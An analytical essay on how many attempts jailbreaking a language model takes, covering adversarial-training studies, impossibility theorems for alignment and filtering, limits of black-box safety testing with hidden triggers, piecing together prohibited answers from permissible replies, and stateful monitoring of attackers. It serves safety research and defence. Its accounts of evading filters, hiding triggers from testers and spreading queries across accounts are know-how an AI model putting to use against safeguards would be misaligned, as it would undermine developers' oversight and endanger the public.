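The number of attempts needed to gain those ten bits varies enormously. Suppose that exactly one of 2^20 equally likely prompts works and the attacker wants to narrow the list to 2^10. This takes 1,047,552 attempts if each reply rules out only one prompt, and ten if each reply halves the list. An attacker who finds the same information on a website makes no attempts, and the provider has no record of it. Once the list is down to 2^10, a 90% chance of success takes at least 922 attempts if all failures look alike, compared with 943,719 for the full list. If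 each reply carries one bit, it takes at least 10 attempts instead of 20.

Prior knowledge lowers the guaranteed minimum number of attempts only if it raises q. A leaked description of a developer's training process, even one hundreds of pages long, might not make any prompt more likely to work. But if an attacker finds a prompt that works on a similar model and has a 5% chance of working on the target, then q is at least 5%, no matter how many forms the target's safeguards could have taken. At most 4.3 bits of protection remain, and the guaranteed minimum for a 90% chance of success falls to 18 attempts, even without useful feedback.

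Related systems do share errors. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a series of four classifiers to block descriptions of injuries in stories. Texts that people had written to fool the last classifier fooled the three earlier ones nearly as well, so most of its weaknesses were probably old ones that training had failed to remove. Transfer was fairly easy in this case because the earlier classifiers were weaker and had much of the same training data. However, the last classifier caught many of the texts that had fooled the earlier ones. Shared structure can therefore also help a developer, since one round of training may remove a whole family of errors, whereas scattered errors might have to be fixed one by one.

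The value of q depends on the attacker as well as on the safeguards. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models make better attackers. A developer who has measured how long one group of testers takes can't assume that a more knowledgeable group would take as long.

### Does a tenfold safer model take only slightly longer to break?

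Some people in online discussions of AI safety argue that each time a developer makes random attempts ten times less likely to succeed, a person searching for a jailbreak needs only a fixed amount of extra time. Their reasoning is that the developer has to prepare for every possible attack, while the attacker can study the finished safeguards and needs only one attack that works. If they are right, making random attempts a thousand times less likely to succeed would add only three times that fixed amount. Others have replied that defences don't generally behave like this, since piercing far thicker armour on a tank takes a far more powerful gun.

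A combination lock shows when the claim would be true. With ten digits on each dial, every extra dial makes a random guess ten times less likely to open the lock. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can set the dials one at a time, and an extra dial adds at most ten tries. Without the clicks, the thief learns only whether the lock has opened, and an extra dial makes the search ten times as long.

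A logarithmic law therefore requires feedback that works like the clicks. Each tenfold cut in q adds log2(10), or about 3.3, bits to what the attacker must learn. For each cut to add the same amount of time, replies must supply information at a steady rate even as jailbreaks become rarer. Learning only whether an attempt succeeded isn't enough, because the most information this can provide per attempt falls from 0.08 bits at a 1% success rate to 0.00018 bits at 0.001%. The errors must also be arranged so that a near miss points towards a success, and the attacker must be able to recognise one.

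Głuch and Urbanke prove a bound with the same logarithmic shape. Let δ be a classifier's ordinary error rate and η its adversarial risk, and suppose that, averaged over training runs, the probability of an error on any input within the attacker's reach is at most Cδ. Then the attacker needs at least log2(η/(3Cδ)) queries. With η = 0.2, C = 1 and δ at one in a million, that is about 16 queries, and each tenfold cut in δ adds about 3.3. This is only a lower bound, and the number of queries actually needed could rise much faster. The condition on C also fails if attackers know of a weak spot that survives retraining. If a developer cuts the random success rate tenfold by fixing common errors but leaves such a spot untouched, an informed attacker needs no extra queries.

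Supporters of the logarithmic claim cite the study by Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model continued fan-fiction stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. The researchers trained a baseline classifier and then retrained it on examples that had fooled it. Contractors wrote some of these examples by hand and others with an editing tool, and GPT-3 paraphrased the rest. The researchers then measured how long contractors took to fool the baseline and final classifiers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

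| Measurement | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries per 100,000 accepted continuations | 3.0 (0–7.0) | 2.2 (0–5.6) |
| Average time to fool it with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Average time to fool it without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The study doesn't support its supporters' claim, because the random failure rate never fell tenfold. The estimated rate fell by about a quarter, and each estimate is based on only 2 missed injuries among 2,447, so the true rate may not have fallen at all. If search time were proportional to the rarity of failures, it would have risen by 36%, but it doubled, so the estimates taken at face value suggest the opposite of the claim.

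Even if the rate had fallen tenfold, two classifiers could not have shown whether attack time follows the logarithmic law or doubles at every step, because an increase from 13 to 26 minutes fits both patterns. Telling them apart would require a third classifier, ten times more reliable again. An attack on it would take 39 minutes under the logarithmic law and 52 minutes if the time doubled at every step.

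The study supports the weaker claim that a guided search can be far shorter than a random one. At the baseline's failure rate, someone would have to read about 33,000 random accepted continuations to find one injury, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes. But the contractors had much better feedback than users of a commercial model get. The tool showed the classifier's score as they typed, listed replacement words ranked by how much each would lower it, and highlighted the words that affected the score most. The highlighting relied on calculations inside the classifier, which a black-box attacker can't make.

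The times also depend on what the searchers knew and what they counted as a success. Contractors tended to find borderline cases, especially against the later classifiers. The researchers found more blatant injuries when they used the tool themselves, partly because they had different ideas about where to look. Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022) that it had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and that it had fallen short.

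A direct test of the logarithmic claim would need at least three classifiers whose random failure rates differ by factors of ten. Some contractors would see a live score, and others would see only whether the classifier had blocked the text. If the claim depends on feedback, as in the lock example, search times should rise by roughly equal steps each time the failure rate falls tenfold for contractors who see scores, and much more steeply for the rest.

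## The view that no safeguard can exclude success

Anthropic considers it probable that no AI model can be fully robust to jailbreaks, and some theorists have tried to prove it. If they are right, a developer can make the search for a jailbreak long or easy to detect, but can't make success impossible.

### Outweighing the training with a long prompt

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture. A model trained on both polite and abusive text can produce either, so they write its overall distribution of text, P, as

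P = αP₋ + (1−α)P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but the argument applies whenever α stays above zero, which they believe is true of any realistic training method.

They add two conditions. First, when the behaviour in each sentence is scored from −1 to +1, sentences drawn from P₋ must have an average score no higher than a negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before them. Second, the two components must stay distinguishable as more sentences are drawn from P₋, which means that the KL divergence of P₋'s distribution over the next sentence from P₊'s must average more than β.

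A prompt shifts the balance between the components because the model continues a text in a way that fits it. The arithmetic is the same as in the sequential test described earlier. Each sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than β, on average, to the natural logarithm of the odds on P₋. Those odds start close to α, so they become even after about ln(1/α)/β sentences, after which P₋ soon dominates. If α is one in 66 million and β is 6, three sentences make the odds about even and a fourth raises them to about 400 to 1.

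The theorem allows a small tolerance τ. It guarantees that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + τ, and that a sufficient length for this prompt, in sentences, is

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/τ) + ln 4) / β.

Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 by comparing Llama models with copies they had trained to show an unwanted attitude, such as opposition to immigration. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives a sufficient length of two to seven sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds at most 1.4 sentences, and so does generating a thousand replies and releasing only the best-behaved one. Fixed instructions at the start of every conversation help more, because the sufficient length grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more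 to outweigh them.

The theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* applies only if some component of the model keeps behaving badly, although the paper's conference slides state that a long enough prompt can always misalign a model with frozen weights. Suppose a model inserts a harmful sentence at random once in every million sentences, whatever came before. The behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely, and the theorem doesn't apply because the model has no such component. Real models respond to context, so the example is extreme, but it means that only experiments can show whether a particular kind of prohibited help forms a lasting component. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues covered attitudes, which tend to affect everything a speaker says. Detailed technical help with a weapon may not work the same way.

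### Reaching the harmful zone

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) base their argument on the number of harmful replies a model could give. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a prohibited subject, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. The concept alone determines which replies are possible, and each reply is either harmful or safe. Su and colleagues assume that safety training makes harmful replies less likely without eliminating them.

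If n replies are possible, the model's response to a prompt is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. Each such list is a point in a shape called a simplex. The point is in the harmful zone if the harmful replies have a total probability of at least p, a small threshold, and in the safety zone otherwise. A prompt that puts the model in the harmful zone counts as a jailbreak. If the threshold is 1%, an attacker with such a prompt may still need about 100 replies, on average, to get a harmful one.

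An ε-bounded adversary can reword the query so as to move the point towards the harmful zone by a distance of up to ε. This distance measures how far the attacker can push the model, not how many attempts it takes. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that such an adversary can find a jailbreak:

1 − D × (1 − Φ(a_ε)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With h harmful replies among the n possible ones,

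a_ε = a + ε√(n−1), where a ≈ (h − 1 − (n−1)p) / √((n−1)p(1−p)).

Suppose that training is equally likely to leave the model at any point of the simplex. Then Φ(a) is roughly the share of the simplex in the harmful zone. Adding every point within a distance ε of that zone raises the share to Φ(a_ε), which leaves a share of 1 − Φ(a_ε) that the attacker can't reach. Real training favours safe points, and it makes any out-of-reach point at most D times as likely as it would be under the equal-likelihood assumption. The chance that training leaves the model out of reach is therefore at most D × (1 − Φ(a_ε)).

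For example, suppose that 10,001 replies are possible, 111 of them are harmful, and the threshold is 1%. Then a is about 1, and the harmful zone covers 84% of the simplex. For an attacker with a reach of 0.01, a_ε is about 2, and only 2.2% of the simplex is out of reach. If D is 1, a jailbreak is within reach for at least 98% of the models that training might produce. If D is 10, the guaranteed share falls to 78%, and if D is 45, there is no guarantee.

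A factor of 45 is tiny in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Training that narrowed the spread of outcomes by 0.1% in every direction would raise their density about 22,000 times. If training always left the model out of reach, D would be large enough to reduce the bound to zero or less. The theorem therefore can't refute a developer's claim to have trained a model this well. Su and colleagues accept that the result holds only if training hasn't concentrated the model in an extremely safe area. They doubt that training can do this, because the possible wordings of a harmful reply far outnumber the safe replies in any hand-made set. But a model can give nearly all its probability to a handful of refusals, however many harmful wordings exist.

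The 98% in the example is also a share of trained models, not of attempts. It doesn't mean that 98% of prompts work.

Su and colleagues used the analysis to improve training. For harmful requests, their method trains the model to stay close to the answers an earlier version gives when a safety reminder is added to the same request. Across eleven kinds of test, the method cut the average attack success rate from 42% to 37%, while a score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

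### Filters that compute less than the model

A developer might add a separate filter to catch what training misses. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) considers a filter that reads each prompt and must let harmless ones through. Its designers can query the model while they build the filter but can't see the model's weights, and the filter runs much faster than the model.

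Ball and colleagues' theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that anyone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. Cryptographers have good candidates but no unconditional proof. Under this assumption, the theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Any user could send the harmful prompts without a secret arrangement with the model's makers.

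The proof relies on the model having more computation available than the filter. Some differences between two texts can be detected only with enough computation. A model with time for that computation can respond to the difference, but a filter without it effectively cannot tell the texts apart, and more training data won't help. In practice, filters are usually smaller than the models they protect, because running a second large model would add delay and cost. Ball and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

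However, the theorem may require a much wider gap than this. Ball and colleagues define a puzzle that takes t steps as secure if it resists anyone limited to t^c sequential steps, for some c below 1. If c were one half and the model took 10^12 steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to a million sequential steps. It would not cover a filter that took a tenth as many steps as the model, let alone one that took as many.

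The model in the proof is also specially built. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body can't inspect a proprietary model, so any filter it uses has to work for every possible model, and one counterexample is enough to show that a filter doesn't. This argument is strong against a regulator that relies on external filters to control a developer it doesn't trust. It is weaker against a developer filtering its own model, because the theorem gives no reason to think an ordinary model behaves like the constructed one.

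Their main experiment provides little evidence about computation. They sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to two public filters. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. But Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, and one of the models it protected had only 3 billion, so a lack of computing power can't explain why prompts got past it. In a further test, prompts that took some work to decode got past the filters more often in most cases, which fits the theory better.

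A second theorem covers filters that read the model's output, including filters that run for longer than the model. It applies only when nobody can tell from the output whether it will cause harm. Ball and colleagues' example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Much of the misuse that developers worry about is closer to this easy case, since an expert can usually recognise working instructions for a weapon. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' example.

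Two variants in the appendix apply to much more powerful input filters. If the model has a cryptographic key that the attacker can use, no filter that runs in feasible time can recognise the harmful prompts, even one with more computing power than the model. This would matter if someone had sabotaged the model during training, but it is less relevant to an attacker searching for a flaw in an unsabotaged model.

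Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs about as much computation as the model, and access to the model's internals. Refusal training meets both conditions because the model itself produces the refusal. The theorem is therefore a reason not to rely solely on filters that use much less computation than the model, but it doesn't apply to every combination of safeguards.

### From existence to cost

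None of the three arguments establishes how many attempts an attacker needs. Wolf and colleagues come closest by deriving a prompt length, but even a short prompt can take very many attempts to find.

Their own mixture model implies that a suitable prompt is hard to find by random search. Suppose an attacker draws prompts at random from the model's ordinary output, P. A prompt may raise or lower the weight of the ill-behaved component from α, but by Bayes' rule the average weight over all such prompts is still exactly α. The weight can therefore reach one half for at most a fraction 2α of the prompts, however long they are. With ln(1/α) between 18 and 30, the attacker needs on average at least 33 million attempts at the low end of that range and 5 trillion at the high end. Yet two to seven sentences are enough for a suitable prompt. The sufficient length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, while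 the average number of random attempts grows at least in proportion to 1/α.

An attacker who already knows what text from the ill-behaved component looks like might succeed on the first attempt. The two cases differ in q, the attacker's best prior chance, and the theorem is consistent with both because it doesn't bound q.

The other two arguments leave out the search. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can find the best rewording available to them. In Ball and colleagues' construction, an attacker who knows how the model was built needs only one attempt, and the theorem doesn't cover attackers who have to discover the weakness.

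All three arguments also apply only to systems that remain useful. A service that refused every request would have no jailbreaks. Su and colleagues assume the model does not do this, and Ball and colleagues require filters to accept harmless prompts. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, α could be zero if a model had never learned the prohibited material. A developer can therefore avoid these results by giving up some usefulness, which may be worthwhile for knowledge that few honest users need.

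### The defender's own search

Developers also have to search to find out whether a jailbreak exists, and a test with no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1−p)^n. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 such trials, the bound is 0.03%, and an attacker with that success rate would have an even chance of succeeding within about 2,300 attempts. Ruling out rates above one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure.

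Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, states that if a failure occurs on 0.1% of test prompts, a 95% chance of finding it requires 2,996 queries. The proof shows only that 2,996 queries are enough, and 2,995 are also enough. An attacker with a 0.1% success rate needs the same number of attempts for a 95% chance of success, so a tester who samples at random has no advantage over an attacker who does the same.

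These figures assume that the test prompts resemble what users will send. Srivastava's main results concern what happens when they don't. Suppose a model behaves unsafely on a set of trigger prompts and exactly like a safe model on all others. Triggers make up a share t of test prompts but a larger share u of prompts in real use. With probability (1−t)^m, none of m test prompts is a trigger, and the safe and unsafe models then produce identical test records. Any estimate of the average harm in real use must therefore have an expected error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

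(uL/4) × (1−t)^m,

where L is the difference in harm between trigger prompts and other prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. If triggers are one in a million test prompts but half of real use, and L is 1, the error after 100,000 tests is at least 0.11. Jailbreaks can easily create a gap like this, because a prompt that testers almost never try can become common once an attacker has found it.

Learning from earlier replies does not help a tester if the triggers are scattered at random. Each new prompt then has the same chance t of being a trigger, so m prompts find one with probability at most mt, which is the bound Nq in different notation. But Srivastava's bound on the error, (tL/4) × (1−mt), is much weaker in this case. If t is one in a million, the error bound is less than one in four million, and a tester who always reported no danger would be nearly right. To get a large error with an adaptive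 tester, Srivastava adds a cryptographic assumption, under which someone with secret information can trigger unsafe behaviour at will and no feasible amount of testing would reveal it. As with Ball and colleagues' theorems, the proof uses a specially constructed model.

Srivastava recommends also looking inside the model, with a probe that detects when a trigger is active. Suppose the probe is right 95% of the time on both trigger prompts and other prompts. By Srivastava's formula, about 1.2 million samples of real use, and as many test samples, are enough to estimate average harm to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. But a developer who could judge the replies to samples of real use could average their harm directly, and about 18,400 samples would be enough. In that case, the benefit comes from seeing real use rather than from the probe.

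### The Jailbreak Oracle

Developers can also see a model's token probabilities, which many attackers can't. In *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to ask whether a given model, prompt and method of choosing tokens can produce a prohibited reply with a likelihood above a stated threshold.

Ordinary sampling is a poor way to find out whether a model can give a harmful reply, because it mostly returns the most common replies, which are usually refusals. Checking every reply is impractical, because even with two options for each token, there are about 10^12 possible 40-token replies. Boa, a program by Lin and colleagues, treats the possible replies as a branching tree. It calculates the probability of each branch and uses an automated judge to decide which branches to explore first.

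They tested it on 90 harmful requests and five small models, with a limit of 25 minutes per request. The table shows how many of the 90 searches on each model had each outcome.

| Model | Found a prohibited reply | Finished without finding one | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 81 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 5 | 84 | 1 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 15 | 74 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 47 | 15 | 28 |
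| Qwen 3 (8B) | 28 | 17 | 45 |

Lin and colleagues first describe a completed search that finds no prohibited reply as provisional evidence, but later call it a guarantee that none exists above the threshold. The first description is right, because Boa skips any branch that contains one of 22 words typical of refusals, such as "cannot". Harmful replies can contain these words too, so the search can miss one.

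The results also depend on how the model chooses tokens. In some cases, the share of requests with a prohibited reply from Llama 3 rose from under 30% to nearly 100% when the model always chose from a fixed number of candidate tokens instead of dropping the least likely ones. A developer who tests one setting and deploys another could badly misjudge the risk.

A reply can count as found even if an attacker is very unlikely to see it. Lin and colleagues' default threshold is one ten-thousandth of the likelihood of a typical reply of the same length, and any particular long reply is extremely unlikely. If each token had an 80% chance, a given 100-token reply would appear about once in 5 billion generations, and a reply at the threshold would appear about once in 50 trillion. Lin and colleagues write that a reply found at this threshold could appear once in 10,000 generations, but the 1 in 10,000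 is relative to the likelihood of a typical reply.

A prohibited answer can be worded in very many ways. The success rate per attempt is the combined probability of all these wordings, which may be far higher than the probability of any one of them. A developer would learn more from an estimate of this total than from a single example. But the estimate would apply only to the prompt tested, and an attacker can choose any prompt.

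## The view that disclosed knowledge is the right thing to limit

The searches described so far end when the model gives a prohibited reply, but an attacker may not need one. A question about common frauds against elderly people could come from a fraudster or from a worried relative, and a model that answers it hasn't broken any rule. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker can assemble a prohibited answer from several such replies that each look permissible. If they are right, the number of attempts before the first jailbreak is the wrong measure, since the attacker may learn the whole answer without one. This attacker is searching for the harmful knowledge itself, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin's leakage mainly concerns the safeguard and the system behind it.

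### Scoring what the attacker learns

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants to force the model to produce a prohibited output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a harmful question, and benefits from any reply that helps them work it out. Stopping every jailbreak defeats the security adversary but not necessarily the inferential one.

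To measure an inferential adversary's progress, they compare the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before the conversation, p, with the probability afterwards, p′. The impermissible information leakage is

p′ log2(p′/p).

A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, so the logarithm alone would be the same for both, although an attacker in the second case still knows almost nothing. Multiplying by p′ gives 2.85 bits for the first rise and 0.03 bits for the second.

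For a whole service, the measure is the average leakage over the replies the model might give. It counts only answers that would be harmful to know, whereas ordinary mutual information also counts what an attacker learns about harmless ones. The measure also avoids one problem with automated judges, since a reply that sounds dangerous but teaches the attacker nothing scores zero.

### Six replies per question

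The experiment used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public collection used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Glukhov and colleagues kept the questions that at least one of two safety classifiers flagged: 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity. Three small models attacked four models with about 70 billion parameters, one of which had been trained by unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The attacking model could send at most six questions, and classifiers screened both those questions and the replies. The experiment excluded any WMDP question on which the attacking model was already about 97% sure of an answer.

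Attackers who pieced together permissible replies learned more on average than attackers who used an established automated jailbreak method. They also corrected a larger share of their initial wrong answers, and the classifiers flagged them less often. In one example, piecing replies together raised the attacker's confidence in the correct answer from 10% to 98.5%, a leakage of 3.25 bits. The jailbreak method raised it to 80% on the same question, a leakage of 2.4 bits.

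The test probably makes this kind of attack look easier than it usually is. An attacker guessing among four options lacks only two bits, so six replies that supply a third of a bit each would be enough. Someone who has to produce a working procedure has no such list of options. The comparison may also be unfair to the jailbreak method, whose designers advertised success in twenty queries, not six. Some questions required a single fact that the attacker couldn't work out from other facts. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that such questions were more common in chemistry, which may be why the method did worse there than in biology. A safeguard that blocks direct questions may still work well for such facts.

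### Information censorship

If the danger lies in what the attacker learns, a developer could limit that directly. Glukhov and colleagues call a safeguard an information censorship mechanism if it keeps the expected harmful leakage from k replies below a chosen limit, ε. The limit must hold for every set of k questions and every starting belief in a collection the developer specifies.

The paper's example of such a mechanism is randomised response, which survey researchers developed to protect people who answer sensitive questions. The user gets the model's real reply with probability t, and otherwise gets a safe text, such as a blank. The blanks come at random and so reveal nothing, unlike an ordinary refusal. To keep the leakage from one reply below ε, the developer sets t to ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing reply the model could give.

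Suppose that a harmful answer is one of 2^20 equally likely possibilities, that the model could reveal it in one reply, and that ε is 0.05 bits. Then t is 0.05/20, and users get a real reply once in 400 attempts. If blanks are worthless to honest users, the service loses 99.75% of its usefulness wherever the mechanism applies. Limiting the total leakage from 800 replies to one bit would require lowering t to one in 16,000. Glukhov, Han and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper, *A False Sense of Safety* (2024), that real replies could become quite rare. That version presents randomised response as the main proposed defence, while the published version moves it to an appendix.

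The limit covers only the average, and some attackers will learn much more. Attackers who keep repeating the question need 400 attempts on average, but about 22% of them get the whole answer within 100. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024), a paper on hiding sensitive attributes in data, measures leakage by the gain in the chance of a correct guess, much as Issa and colleagues do. By that measure, a single randomised reply leaks 11.4 bits, because it raises the chance from about one in a million to about one in 400.

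### When small leaks add up

Limiting the leakage from a single reply is easier than checking every possible set of k replies. Glukhov and colleagues therefore try to prove that if one reply leaks at most ε, then k replies leak at most kε plus a term for dependence between the replies. This term is zero if the replies are independent once the true answer is fixed.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose a question has three possible answers that the attacker considers equally likely, and only the first would be harmful to know. If the first answer is true, the model says yes or no at random each time. If the second is true, it always says yes, and if the third is true, it always says no. After one reply, the attacker's belief in the first answer is still one third, so the harmful leakage is zero. But a yes followed by a no proves that the first answer is true. Two replies leak 0.14 bits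 on average, although the theorem would allow none.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which sums a quantity over all answers when it should include only the harmful ones. The sum over harmful answers can be negative, whereas the sum over all answers can't. The argument works for ordinary mutual information, and for harmful leakage if ε covers the attacker's starting beliefs and every belief the attacker might reach during the search. In the example, the second reply can leak 0.14 bits to someone who has already seen the first, so the developer would have to set ε to at least 0.14.

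### From bits to replies

If leakage adds up, a limit per reply implies a minimum number of replies. Let H be the attacker's initial uncertainty about a secret, in bits, and let L be the most that any reply can add to what the attacker already knows. N replies add at most NL bits, so learning the whole secret takes at least

N ≥ H/L.

For example, suppose a procedure involves ten independent choices, each with sixteen equally likely options. Specifying all ten takes 40 bits, so if each reply discloses 0.05 bits, the attacker needs at least 800 replies. If the attacker accepts a 10% chance of error, Fano's inequality lowers the minimum to 700.

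The minimum holds only while the safeguards keep L small. A jailbreak could release all 40 bits in one reply, so an attacker can either find a jailbreak or assemble the answer from permissible replies. If a jailbreak takes 200 attempts and assembly takes 800, strengthening the safeguards against jailbreaks lengthens the attack. Once a jailbreak takes more than 800 attempts, further strengthening doesn't slow an attacker who can assemble the answer instead, though a developer who counts only the attempts needed for a jailbreak would still report progress.

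Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, apply the same rule to secrets in company files that an AI assistant can look up when answering employees' questions. They define the leakage of each reply given all earlier replies, which avoids the error about adding up. Their example is a project code of nine random digits, which has 10^9 possible values, or about 30 bits. An attacker needs at least 30 replies if each is only a yes or no, and at least 598 if each leaks 0.05 bits.

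They also describe an illustrative case in which an attacker learns about half of a secret from ten replies, which they say is consistent with roughly 0.05 bits per reply. At that rate, ten replies give the attacker half a bit, which is half of a one-bit secret but less than 2% of the nine-digit code. To learn half of the code in ten replies, the attacker would need 1.5 bits from each.

The case is meant to show the effect of differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that no single record can change the results much. Balashov and colleagues consider a model trained this way, but such training limits only what the model retains from its training data. It doesn't protect a code that the assistant reads from a file while answering, so the company would need a separate limit on access to the file or on what the replies disclose.

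### How many bits is a harmful answer?

The rule suits the nine-digit code well because the code's possible values are known, no outside source contains it, and an employee without clearance has no legitimate need for it. Harmful knowledge usually has none of these three properties.

Nobody has an agreed list of the possible answers to a question about building a weapon, or of their probabilities. The number of bits the attacker needs depends on whether two wordings of the same procedure count as one answer or two, and on how many different procedures would work. If 2^10 of the 2^40 procedures in the earlier example would work, the attacker needs 30 bits rather than 40, and the minimum number of replies falls from 800 to 600.

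Glukhov and colleagues answer part of this objection by requiring the limit to hold for a collection of starting beliefs. In the experiment, they avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions and reading the probabilities from the attacking model. A developer still has to decide which beliefs to include. If the collection is too narrow, it may leave out the beliefs of real attackers. If it is broad enough to cover someone who needs only an ordinary chemistry fact to settle their last doubt, that fact counts as a leak and the developer has to censor it.

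The difficulty is older than language models. *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (2018) argued that many proposed leakage measures lacked a clear practical meaning or model of the attacker. Glukhov and colleagues specify an attacker, but they don't relate the number of bits leaked to the amount of harm. Half a bit about the last step an attacker is missing could enable more harm than ten bits about steps that any textbook covers.

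### Textbooks and second accounts

An attacker who settles six of the ten choices from textbooks has only 16 bits left to learn, so the minimum falls from 800 replies to 320. A reply that repeats the textbooks leaks nothing to this attacker. The measure of impermissible leakage accounts for both effects because it starts from what the attacker already believes. But the experiment started from the small model's own knowledge and gave that model no search engine. Some of what it learned from the larger models might have been just as easy to find online, so the results don't show how much those models would add to what a real attacker could learn.

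Glukhov and colleagues draw a comparison with data privacy. Organisations used to publish personal data after removing names, and researchers then identified people by combining the data with other sources. Differential privacy addressed this by limiting how much a release could add to what was known about any one person. The comparison supports their point that checking each output separately isn't enough. But a person's record is a small part of a dataset, and a statistician can hide its influence while keeping the totals roughly right. Dangerous biological knowledge overlaps with the knowledge doctors use, so it is much harder to hide one and keep the other.

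Attackers can also spread their questions over several conversations or accounts. Glukhov and colleagues allow for separate conversations by assuming that the safeguard can't take earlier replies into account, so their k must be the total number of replies the attackers can pool. If a developer allows 100 replies per account, eight accounts can collect the 800 replies in the earlier example. The mathematics doesn't provide a value for k, which depends on how well the developer can link accounts.

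### What honest users lose

Glukhov and colleagues accept that strict limits would burden legitimate users, and they prove a bound on how useful a censored reply can be. Let U be the answer to an honest user's question and T the answer to a harmful one. If the safeguard limits harmful leakage to ε per reply, the information that a reply gives about U is at most

ε + H(U|T) + R.

Here H(U|T) is the uncertainty about U that remains for someone who knows T, and R is what the reply reveals about harmless answers to the harmful question. The bound applies to every harmful question on the developer's list, so the question with the smallest total sets the limit.

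The reasoning is that anything a reply reveals about U is either information about T or information that knowing T would not provide. The safeguard limits the harmful part of the first kind to ε, and the second kind can't exceed H(U|T).

For instance, suppose a doctor wants to know which of eight equally likely treatments works against a pathogen, so the answer carries three bits of information. Suppose also that anyone who knew how to make the pathogen more dangerous could work out the treatment, and that every answer to the harmful question counts as harmful. Then H(U|T) and R are both zero, and with ε at 0.05 the doctor can learn at most 0.05 bits about the treatment from a reply. If someone with the harmful knowledge would still have two bits of uncertainty about the treatment, the limit is 2.05 bits.

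Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences inevitably make models less useful to honest users. Their theorem supports this for users whose questions overlap with harmful ones. If someone asks for a cake recipe, H(U|T) equals the user's whole uncertainty, and the bound allows a complete answer. The proven loss of usefulness falls mainly on people such as doctors, biosecurity researchers and network defenders, who may be among those a developer most wants to help.

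Their unlearned model gives a rough idea of the trade-off in practice. Unlearning cut its score on WMDP from 66% to 37.5%, where guessing would give about 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 76%. The researchers lacked the resources to search for the best settings, so a better trade-off may be possible. But attackers who pieced together permissible replies still learned about as much from this model as from the others, which suggests the general knowledge it kept was enough to help them.

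## The view that defenders gain by watching the whole search

An attacker who needs 800 permissible replies, or a million failed attempts, has to send every prompt to the developer's service, so the developer can watch the whole search. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) argued in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that defenders were neglecting this advantage. Earlier defences judged each input separately, but a service can also keep a history of inputs and check it for signs of a search. If the developer recognises the attacker before the attempt that would succeed, the safeguards don't have to stop that attempt.

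Watching the whole search helps defenders more when attackers look different from ordinary users and when starting again with a new account is difficult or expensive.

### How flags add up

Suppose a service flags 0.1% of ordinary users' interactions and 50% of an attacker's, where an interaction is one prompt and its reply. A single flag is weak evidence, because a service with 100 million ordinary interactions a day produces 100,000 false flags. But the developer can use the sequential probability ratio test described earlier to combine flags and learn about the attacker. Kaneko and Baldwin analyse the reverse case, in which an attacker uses the test to learn about a model.

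The test keeps a running ratio for each account, starting at 1. An attacker's interaction is 500 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary user's, so each flag multiplies the ratio by 500. An attacker's interaction is about half as likely to go unflagged, so each unflagged interaction halves the ratio. The developer bans the account when the ratio reaches one million.

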